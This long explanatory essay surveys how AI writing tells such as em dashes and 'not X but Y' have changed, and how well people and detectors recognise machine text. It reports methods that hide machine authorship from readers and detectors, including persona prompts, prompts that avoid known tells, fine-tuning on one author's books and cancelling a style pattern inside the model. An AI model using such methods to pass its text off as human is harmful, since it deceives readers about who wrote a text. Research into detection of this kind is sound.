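Counting tells catches the phrases, but it doesn't measure how overused each one is. An expression at twice the human rate counts as much as one at 116 times. If Anthropic cut "this matters" from 116 times the human rate to three times, readers might welcome the change, but the total would stay the same. One habit can also count several times, since "this matters", "why … matters" and "matters most" are separate entries. The 4% fall between the two Opus models therefore may or may not hide a real improvement.

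Astra is the clearest evidence that a model's use of the best-known AI words is a poor guide to the other signs of AI writing. It uses these words, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers did, but its overall vocabulary is about twice as far from theirs as that of Opus 5.5. It also uses corrective phrases like "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as they did.

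### Why the models changed

Graphite sells services to companies that publish on the web, so it has a commercial interest in how machine-written articles look. But it has put the articles and the tells online to download, so anyone can repeat its counts of dashes or phrases.

The counts don't show why the models changed. Druck's guess to Franzen was that developers test for particular tells and try to remove them. A 99% drop from one version to the next does look deliberate, but OpenAI's goblins show that training can change a habit without anyone intending it.

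The pattern also bears on whether developers want to hide where their text comes from. To get Opus 5.5 past detectors, Anthropic would have needed to deal with the dash and the obscure tells, thousands of which remain. That fits a company responding to complaints about style, but it fits equally well with one that wants to fool human readers and doesn't care about detection software. The dash was both the tell that users found most tiresome and the one that readers knew best, so counting tells can't distinguish the two motives.

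### When a dash points to a person

An em dash can now be evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose a 500-word article was written by either a person or Opus 5.5. Druck found that Opus 5 used em dashes at about the human rate, so its 2.92 per 1,000 words approximates the rate for people. At that rate, a person's article would contain 1.46 dashes on average. If each dash occurs independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^−1.46, or about 0.77. Opus 5.5 averages only 0.0075 dashes per 500 words, so the chance of finding at least one in its article is about 0.0075.

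A dash is therefore roughly 100 times as likely in the person's article as in the model's. In a separate study, Graphite estimated that half of the articles now published online are AI-generated. Starting from those even odds, a reader who sees a dash should be about 99% sure that a person wrote the article, although the old rule that dashes are a sign of AI would lead them to conclude the opposite.

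A missing dash is much weaker evidence. About 23% of the human articles would have no dash, compared with more than 99% of the model's, so a missing dash favours the model by only about four to one.

People use dashes less evenly than the assumption of independence implies. The rates in Freeburg's human essays varied about fiftyfold. Suppose a third of writers use 8.76 dashes per 1,000 words and the rest use none. The average is still 2.92, but only about 33% of the human articles contain a dash, and the ratio drops from 100 to 1 to about 44 to 1. Dashes also come in pairs around an aside, so the second one often adds no new evidence. If nearly all of Opus 5.5's dashes came from a few articles, even fewer of its texts would contain one and the ratio would rise again.

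A bigger difficulty is that a reader seldom knows which model may have written an article. Suppose one machine-written article in ten comes from a model that still uses dashes at Opus 5's rate, and Opus 5.5 wrote the others. About 8% of the machine-written articles will then contain a dash, so the ratio falls to about nine to one and most of the evidence is lost.

The human rate is uncertain too, and whether a model overuses em dashes depends on which people it is compared with. The Economist made its own comparison in July 2026, giving ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its articles and having them write their own versions without consulting the web. The piece also ran in Hindustan Times as *How to spot AI writing* (2026), and the blogger Gruber (2026) quotes the method and some of the results. Across 1.2 million words, Claude was the only model that used more em dashes than the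 human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study. The Economist also compared the machine texts with American newspapers and popular novels, so its human writers were mostly professional journalists and novelists, while Graphite's wrote for the web at large.

People may also be using fewer em dashes. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. Druck had only anecdotes like this, but if enough writers give up dashes to avoid suspicion, the human rate from before ChatGPT will overstate how often people use them now. A dash would then be weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

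### Fewer dashes, less natural

Using fewer dashes doesn't necessarily make a model sound more like a person. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark called AA-PersonalityBench, which compares how models communicate by default by giving them the same 900 English questions with no system prompt. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the results for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Em dashes fell by 99%, from 6.4 per reply in the previous version, Fable 5.1, to about one every 20 replies in Fable 5.2.

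Its replies are also 43% shorter, but that explains very little of the drop. Cutting Fable 5.1's replies by 43% would still leave about 3.6 dashes in each.

Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of only 25% in the comparison of how naturally the two versions express themselves. It also rose from the 36th percentile to the 86th for giving the answer first and from the 60th to the 86th for directness, but fell from the 96th to the 47th for informativeness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. This is compatible with the benchmark, since a reply can be clear and still sound clipped.

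Too much changed at once to attribute the low score to the missing dashes. Shorter, less detailed answers could easily explain it. But the result is evidence against the idea that a model sounds more human whenever it loses a well-known sign of AI writing. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic hasn't explained which change in training removed the dashes.

### "Not X but Y"

Sentences of this kind are harder to count than dashes because people often have good reason to write them. A writer might use "The meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday" to correct a mistake, but "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" doesn't correct anything anyone had said.

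*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) uses a program to count how often three sizes of Claude and human writers use "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the version split across two sentences. The title comes from a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct themselves. In speeches, the models used these patterns 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for the human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used them much less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2. In journalism the rates were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.4.

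These results are weak evidence, as Boggia acknowledges. Boggia had only 17 samples of machine oratory, each a few hundred words long, and the human speakers included Jefferson and Lincoln, whose style nobody would expect in an office speech today. Boggia made seven comparisons, and neither of the two notable differences would be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

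The program's mistakes may matter even more. Boggia tested an Italian version against passages that two people had labelled by hand. Its flags were correct 82% of the time in machine text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, adds that only 26 of the 206 passages came from a model, so these percentages are rough.

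If the English program made mistakes at the same rates, which it may not, the human rate in speeches would drop from 14.9 to about 2.5 and the models' rate from 33.5 to about 27. The models would then use the figure roughly eleven times as often as humans, instead of twice as often. In informal answers, the models' rate would be only slightly lower than the human rate, at about 1.1 real cases against 1.4. The two rates would no longer be equal in journalism. The models may therefore overuse the figure more than the published numbers suggest, and in more kinds of writing.

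*Not X, but When* (2026) studies the same construction in Mandarin and considers whether the context calls for it. According to the study, earlier research established which expressions models use too often. Whether the construction suits its context probably explains readers' irritation better than how often it appears, because readers don't notice a correction that actually corrects something.

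Boggia also tried to remove the habit. A one-line instruction cut it by 72% in Italian speeches and 70% in argumentative essays, which brought both close to the human rate. Training was less predictable. When Boggia trained Qwen, a small open model, on pairs of better and worse answers, the habit became slightly more common. Training it on plainly written examples alone cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, far below the human rate of about 12 to 14.

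Boggia regards that last result as an overcorrection and argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each kind of writing. If a model used dashes as often as people do, they would not help readers tell who wrote a text. Opus 5.5 almost never uses them, so a dash is now evidence of a human writer, and readers who still treat dashes as a sign of AI will suspect the wrong texts.

### Signs that a reader is unlikely to see

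Some of the remaining signs are omissions. The Economist found that the models used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any brackets, partly because they wrote longer sentences and quoted no experts. The test may partly explain the missing quotations, since a model with only a summary and no web access has nobody to quote. Readers are unlikely to notice that an article has no brackets, although they can point to a dash.

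Other signs are spread through the whole text. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) measured features that make sentences harder to process, such as rare word sequences. It compared machine-written texts with versions of the same texts translated into Japanese and back. For almost all recent models, the originals contained more word pairs that never occurred in the reference data. The method probably exaggerates this difference, because translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. But most of the models also used rarer word sequences than the human texts did. A reader might find such prose tiring without knowing why or guessing that a machine wrote it.

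Even a strong tell is absent from most articles. An expression that only just meets Graphite's threshold of 250 articles is missing from about 39 out of every 40. Software can add up thousands of faint differences, but someone reading one cover letter sees a few hundred words and has perhaps a dozen tells in mind, several of them out of date. Tests with people are needed to find out whether that reader would recognise the letter as machine-written, because a corpus can show that "this matters" is 116 times too common but not whether readers notice it.

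## Controlled tests: how well people recognise machine text

Researchers have tested how well people recognise machine text since before ChatGPT, and the results seem to contradict one another. Most groups of readers do little better than chance, while a few people are right nearly every time. Removing the stylistic signs can only take away an ability that readers had, so how much they lose depends on who is reading.

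### How a detection test works

Researchers usually collect texts by people, have a model write others on similar subjects, mix them and ask readers to label each one as human or machine. If half the texts are of each kind, someone who guesses will get about 50% right. Some researchers instead show the texts in pairs and ask which one a person wrote. This is easier because readers can compare the two.

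A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between missing a machine text and mistaking a human text for a machine's. If half the texts in a test are machine-written, someone who calls every text human scores 50%. Someone who calls every text machine-written gets the same score but wrongly accuses every honest writer. Careful studies therefore report both the share of machine texts that readers catch and the share of human texts that they wrongly accuse.

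The rate at which readers mistake human text for machine text matters more when machine text is rare. Suppose a reader catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If the two kinds are equally common, nine in ten flags are correct. If only one text in ten is machine-written, half of the flags are wrong.

An uneven mix of human and machine writing can also spoil a test. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, concluded from 2,318 judgments of news items that people can't tell the two apart. But about 98% of the items came from models, which leaves only about 46 judgments of human writing. The reported totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

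### Untrained readers

The best-known experiments were done just before ChatGPT was released. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, dating sites and freelancers' profiles. In the three main experiments, readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written the text 50% to 52% of the time. They did no better when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy or told them after each answer whether they had been right.

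Yet the readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some ideas about how machines write. They were right to be more suspicious of repetitive profiles, which had 47% higher odds of being machine-written. But they were also suspicious of grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in the human profiles. Mentions of family and the word "I" made them less suspicious, although neither helped distinguish human profiles from machine ones.

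The researchers asked a separate group only whether each profile was repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical. A simple rule based on the answers about repetition and nonsense identified the source 58.8% of the time. So readers could see some useful evidence, but they combined it with misleading evidence and did no better than chance.

Jakesch and colleagues then used a program to pick out the machine-written profiles that readers were most likely to think were human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. As a remedy, the researchers suggest an "AI accent", a dialect that people would recognise as a machine's. This is the opposite of suppressing the signs of AI writing, and is much like the ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan proposed for voices.

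But these results are a poor guide to how well people recognise chatbot text. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, on tens of thousands of real profiles, so the models learned to write like the people on those sites. The models hadn't been through the post-training that gives a chatbot its own style, and in 2022 people didn't yet see "delve" as a sign of AI writing.

Later studies have mostly found the same thing, though. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above chance. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. Surgeons correctly identified the authorship of research manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time, and medical school admissions readers were right about 56% of personal statements.

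The review somewhat understates how well people recognise machine text, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. For example, two readers of physical therapy applications identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them.

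Some tests also give readers very little text to judge. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers were close to chance at recognising haiku by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They associated machines with poor word choice and unattractive poems, but a haiku is usually about 17 syllables long, which is too short to include a stock closing paragraph.

### Readers who write with chatbots

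Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first tested five readers on 60 articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the readers never used chatbots for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for machine-written, so they did little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at about four out of five.

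The fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people who often used chatbots for writing, and all four did similarly well. On the first 60 articles, these five experienced readers identified an average of 92.7% of the machine texts and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for machine text.

They then judged 240 more articles without being told how they were doing. The machine articles included some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some by OpenAI's o1-Pro and some by GPT-4o that the researchers had put through a paraphrasing step. For the last batch, the researchers asked the readers which signs they looked for, gave the list to o1-Pro and told it to avoid those signs. A majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, though individual readers made more mistakes.

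| Reader | Machine articles caught (of 150) | Human articles accused (of 150) | Caught in the disguised batch (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 132 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 89 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 146 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 | 140 | 2 | 28 |
| Majority vote | 149 | 0 | 30 |

The best reader made 12 mistakes and the worst made 64, and the average error rate was 9.3%. Voting helped because the five noticed different things, so they were seldom wrong about the same article. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have misjudged two articles in 300, which is close to the actual result. But an employer reading a cover letter alone can't take a vote, so the individual scores are a better guide to what one experienced reader can do.

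The readers explained every verdict, mentioning vocabulary in 53.1% of the explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. The structures they mentioned included "not just this, it's this" and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed that everyone quoted in a machine article sounded the same, and that models wrote "notes" or "explains" where a reporter would write "says". One reader paid attention to names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

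The inexperienced readers looked at vocabulary too, but they suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused. Inexperienced readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, so they mistook a lot of ordinary journalism for AI text.

### Where the skill comes from

The most likely explanation for the gap is feedback. People who use a chatbot for writing always know which text came from the machine, and editing it makes them look closely at the wording. This gives them a steady supply of labelled examples, which most people in these experiments never see.

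Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025). They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, with one passage in each pair written by GPT-4o. Readers who got no feedback chose correctly 55.4% of the time. Readers who learned the answer after each pair averaged 65.1% and improved as they went along. A review, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), cites a similar gain among English teachers, from 61% to 67% after a little practice.

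Feedback also corrected some misplaced confidence. Without it, the Czech readers made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and were then right less than half the time. One reason was that they expected the human passage to be easier to read, but they found GPT-4o's easier in about 70% of pairs.

Milička and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often did no better, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But Milička's team asked how often people used language models for any purpose, and someone who has a chatbot fix computer code every day may see very little of its prose. The Czech passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles.

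Russell's five experienced readers did work such as editing and copywriting, so they may have had a good eye for prose before they used a chatbot. Five people are too few to separate the effect of that skill from the effect of feedback. Language training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the 46 Czech participants with a background in philology had no clear advantage.

The skill isn't limited to those five people. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 readers averaged 87.6% across nine languages. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, so this isn't an estimate for the general public. The differences these readers noticed included a lack of concrete detail and cultural nuance, which would be harder to correct than an overused word. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions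 to research articles, some of them by Claude, and got 108 right. Six of the 12 mistakes were machine texts judged to be human, and six were the reverse.

### People against chatbots

In November 2026, Sophie Körner and two colleagues at Mainz University published a test in *Scientific Reports* of how well people and chatbots recognise machine text. Seventy people each described their own personality in German once, and seven models each did so ten times. Ten people and six chatbots then judged whether a person or a model had written each of the 140 texts. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the people were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%. Both groups mistook machine texts for human ones more often than the reverse.

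The task probably made the machine texts easier to spot. The human judges mentioned their length and their stilted, technical language, while people wrote more in their descriptions about leisure, feelings and relationships, topics on which a chatbot has nothing of its own to report. The models tested also included GPT-3.5 and others that were years old when the study appeared.

People no longer have the advantage over the best models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current chatbots single documents and asked who had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly accused one of 9,687 human ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as good and cost less than three cents a document. Anyone who suspects a text can therefore ask a chatbot and get a better answer than most people could give,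 as long as the text is reasonably long. (The documents averaged 751 words.)

### Writers who expect a check

Users can also try to hide the signs themselves. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with help from Claude and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. Another 251 people then compared pieces from the two groups and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

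Both groups had the chatbot, and most of the submitted pieces were nearly word-for-word copies of its answers, so this result doesn't measure how well the judges could detect AI. Tabach thinks the judges noticed something that the study's measures of style missed. A simpler explanation is that a few warned writers gave up on the chatbot. One of them never used it, and judges picked that writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the figure for the warned group falls to about 52%, which could easily be chance. The clearest result is therefore that people often preferred a piece written by a human to one written mostly by the chatbot.

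### When nobody raises the question

In all these tests, readers are told that some of the texts may come from a machine. People rarely get this warning with real messages, and it makes a large difference. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 people chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. Those who knew that a chatbot was possible were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

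*Most people can't tell* (2026), an article reposted by QOSHE, describes two larger experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology. Most people never considered that AI might have written them, even if they used it for their own writing. Such readers wouldn't notice if the tells were removed. Very obvious tells might have made them suspicious, but people are unlikely to paste an apology into a detector unless it already seems odd.

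### What most readers lose

If most people can't recognise machine text, removing its stylistic signs might matter little to them. Russell's figures support this. Suppose one article in ten is machine-written. When one of the inexperienced readers calls an article machine-written, the chance that it is rises only from 10% to about 11%. When an experienced reader does so, the chance rises to about 76%. Removing the signs therefore deprives inexperienced readers of almost no information.

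Readers also rely on people who are better than they are at recognising machine text. Wikipedia's readers benefit when an editor recognises a bad article and fixes it. Shoppers may see an Amazon reviewer accuse a book of being machine-written, although *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) leaves open whether such reviewers really recognise AI text or only think they do.

Suppressing the stylistic signs of AI writing also removes cues that people could have learned to recognise. The Czech readers improved noticeably within 17 pairs, and people who repeatedly see the same habits might learn some of that skill without a course, if anyone told them when they were right.

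The most serious objection to developers removing these signs is that it changes the text of users who make no effort to hide anything. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that human raters were good at spotting survey answers that respondents had got from a chatbot. According to the paper, this was mainly because the respondents hadn't tried to disguise the answers, and the method is expected to work only "for the moment". Most people paste whatever they get, though a determined cheat could always ask for a rougher answer. If the model's default style no longer stands out, cheating becomes harder to detect even when people make no attempt to disguise it.

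### What experienced readers lose

Vocabulary was the experienced readers' most common clue, but losing some of it didn't affect them all equally. In the batch where o1-Pro tried to avoid the known signs, four of the five caught 92.5% of the machine articles on average, slightly below their 94.2% on the first batch. They mentioned vocabulary less often and had other evidence to use. They also felt less sure, and about 15% of all verdicts on that batch had the lowest confidence rating.

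Reader 3 caught 26 of the 30 machine articles in the first batch and none in the last. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as proof of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Reader 1 still caught most of the machine articles in the last batch but wrongly accused seven of the 30 human writers of using AI, compared with one in the first batch.

Reader 2 relied more than the others on lists of AI words. When the test moved from GPT-4o to Claude, which this reader had never used, missed machine articles rose from one to six and false accusations from none to nine. Three other readers who hadn't used Claude did very well on the same batch, so readers can recognise a model's text without having used the model. Readers who depend on one kind of tell are most at risk of misjudging it.

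This group would have recognised machine text almost as well without the em dash as a clue. In their explanations, they treated dashes as a sign of a human writer, along with brackets and small errors. That was reasonable for the articles they were judging, but it contradicted what most people online believed.

### Newer models

None of these experiments tested human readers on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, the models whose famous tells have declined most, so any estimate for them is indirect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) offers a rough analogy, since it had three generations of models judge one another's writing. The middle generation's accuracy fell from about 62% to 58% on text by the newest models. The newest models were also less accurate on that text, but were still right more than 90% of the time. The judge's generation affected accuracy more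 than the writer's did. If people are similar, experienced readers who keep using the latest models should keep most of their skill, while those who stop will slowly get worse at recognising machine text.

The text still contains evidence of its origin. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A person could check some of the clues the chatbots gave, such as Gemini's clichés and invented quotations, and Russell's readers were already using quotations as a clue in early 2025. It is much less certain that a person would notice enough of these clues in one short letter.

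Specific advice goes out of date sooner. In *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, Rodriguez Louro (2026) listed "genuinely" among the words to watch for and warned that today's signs might stop working within months. Claude Opus 5.5 already uses "is genuinely" far less than Opus 5 did.

Untrained readers could do worse than chance if they rely on em dashes. Suppose someone sees equal numbers of 500-word articles by people and by Opus 5.5 and calls anything with an em dash machine-written. If 77% of the human articles contain a dash, as the simple calculation from Graphite's figures suggests, this reader will be right about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a third of writers use all the dashes, the reader will be right about 34% of the time.

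In a 2024 test by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers correctly identified the source of poems only 46.6% of the time. The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people who do worse than chance can tell human and machine writing apart to some extent, but have the labels the wrong way round. The reader who relies on dashes has the same problem, and a few rounds of feedback would probably correct it.

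## Experiments that strip out the signs: what happens to readers and detectors

Comparing machine text with and without the signs of AI writing is the most direct way to find out how much readers and detectors rely on them. Few experiments do this cleanly. Removing a model's habits usually changes the text in other ways too, and most researchers have tested the result only on people or only on software.

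### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector turns a text into numbers, combines them into a score, and labels the text machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in where the numbers come from.

Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, are trained classifiers. Their developers collect many texts labelled as human or machine and adjust the software until its scores match the labels. The software learns whatever patterns distinguish the two groups, including ones that have no name, so developers don't have to specify signs such as dashes or "delve".

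Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is, given the words before it. Models tend to choose probable words, so a text with few improbable ones looks machine-written. A third kind runs the text through a language model and examines the numbers the model calculates internally. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) presents a detector of this kind.

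Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also wrongly flags more human ones. Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. On a scale of 100, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

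A detector with a middling AUROC can miss most machine texts when it is set to flag few human ones. Suppose the scores of human and machine texts follow two bell curves of the same width. A detector with an AUROC of 80, set to flag only 5% of human texts, will catch about a third of the machine texts.

### A model told to play a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The first results appeared in 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

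Every language model in the games had instructions to convince the questioner that it was human. In some games it also had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed in 56% with the persona and 38% without it. A questioner who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine as the human half the time, so GPT-4.5 with its persona seemed human more often than the real people did.

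Questioners most often explained their verdicts by pointing to linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language. Even ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, about the same share as GPT-4o without a persona. Some questioners judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of removing tells, though. The persona changed the model's character as well as its wording, and it added human habits such as slang, whereas suppression only removes machine habits. Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks can't explain the whole result, because a model has to seem more human than a real person to win. But if the real person happens to type in neat, complete sentences, a little slang might be enough. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether people would have matched the model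 if they too had been playing an introverted 19-year-old.

The comparison does establish that telling the models to seem human achieved little until someone specified what kind of human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

Even in a second experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the same persona still passed for the human 59% of the time. That experiment didn't test GPT-5 without the persona for comparison. Frequent chatbot users did no better than anyone else, as in the Czech study of short passages.

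### Models trained on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared giving a model a persona, which is only an instruction, with further training, which changes the model itself.

The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which included 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the style. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one by a prompted model.

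For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of three human imitations of the same author, making another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the pairs, though no writer judged their own work. None of them knew which passage came from a machine. For each pair, they chose which passage was better written and, with the author's original alongside, which was the closer imitation. The table gives the odds ratios from the 10,920 judgments, with the machine passage's share of choices in brackets.

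| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers preferred the machine passages. These ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them because they divide the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine passage 74% of the time, its odds are about 2.85 to 1 and the human passage's are about 0.35 to 1, which gives a ratio of roughly 8. The trained writers reversed their preference, but on quality they went from strongly preferring the human passages to only mildly preferring the machine ones.

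The detectors' results changed much more. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages by prompted models and 3% of those by fine-tuned models, while GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. Pangram flagged none of the human passages. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so the 3% is a single passage and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still far below 97%.

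Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't ask readers to guess who had written what, so the preferences are only indirect evidence of whether readers recognize AI writing. But among passages by prompted models, the higher the Pangram score, the less the trained writers liked the passage. They were evidently put off by something the software also detected. General readers showed no such dislike.

The familiar faults explained only a minority of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' dislike. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of it, and all three features that the researchers measured accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, the link was much weaker and the share due to clichés was indistinguishable from zero. Removing only the clichés would probably have left most of the problem in place. The study also cites reporting in *The New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned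 imitations from human writing. That comparison was small, but it is closer to a test of whether readers can recognize AI writing.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning isn't perfectly even, because the fine-tuned passages all came from GPT-4o and covered only the living authors. Those differences probably don't explain a drop from 97% to 3%.

### What the detectors had been recognising

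An experiment on post-training suggests why training a model on a few books could make its writing so hard to identify as AI-generated. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news articles, fiction, college essays and other sources. They kept only continuations of about the same length as the human original.

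Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. A machine wrote all of these texts, so the two detectors mostly recognise chatbot style and usually miss machine text that lacks it.

The low detection rates for base models make some sense, because people hardly ever use these models to write letters or essays, so companies that sell detectors have little reason to train them on base-model output. The researchers also discarded incoherent continuations, so the rates cover only the base models' better output. But the gap between base and post-trained models is far too large for this selection to explain, and it extends the earlier finding about words like "nuanced" to everything a detector can pick up. In all five kinds of writing, the post-trained models also shared fewer word sequences with a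 large collection of pre-2023 text than the base models did.

Anand and colleagues then tested whether the features of this style were separate inside the model or linked. When they cancelled a single pattern that post-training had added to the models' internal activity, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of 11 models. In two others it fell by less than six. Cancelling random patterns had no comparable effect. These were open models, much smaller than the leading chatbots, and the two exceptions suggest that the result depends on how a developer does its post-training. In most of the models, though, a single underlying pattern seems to produce many of the features of chatbot style.

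If so, deleting dashes removes a sign of the habit but not the habit itself. Training a model on Han Kang's books presumably replaces the habit and so removes its signs, including the ones nobody had listed.

### What a light edit leaves

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva measured how much of their detector's success came from features a person could point to. They trained a simple classifier only on counts of surface features, and it reached an AUROC of 76 to 82 on one collection of texts and 88 to 91 on another. The full detector, which used a language model's internal numbers, scored 13 to 24 points higher.

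The surface features therefore carry a lot of information, and software can use other evidence once it has exhausted them. The words most typical of the machine texts included "endeavors" and "utilizing", while the human texts were more casual. However, the second collection came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so counting obvious words would probably work less well on text from current models.

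A text's content and structure can also provide evidence that AI wrote it. Jenna Russell, who led the test of experienced readers, looked for such evidence in fiction with Rajendhran and other colleagues in *StoryScope* (2026). They took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five models write stories from the same prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered questions about every story's plot, characters and handling of time. The researchers trained a classifier on the answers, leaving out the questions about style.

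The classifier scored 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed machine stories and human stories wrongly flagged as machine-written. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. The machine stories were more likely to have no subplots (79% against 57%) and had fewer jumps in time. They also conveyed emotion through physical sensations, such as tight chests and cold sweats, in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for human authors, who were more likely to write that somebody felt afraid.

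The researchers tested whether a light edit would hide these choices by having Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove seven kinds of surface fault, including clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation. The classifier's score fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. Cutting purple prose doesn't change a story's structure, such as opening at the first clue and proceeding in order to the reveal.

The small drop is convincing for Gemini's stories, but may not apply to other kinds of text. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words and could be measured on features, such as subplots, that a cover letter doesn't have. Some of the "narrative" features, such as smells and bodily sensations, are also close to style. Russell and colleagues didn't report whether people found the edited stories harder to recognise.

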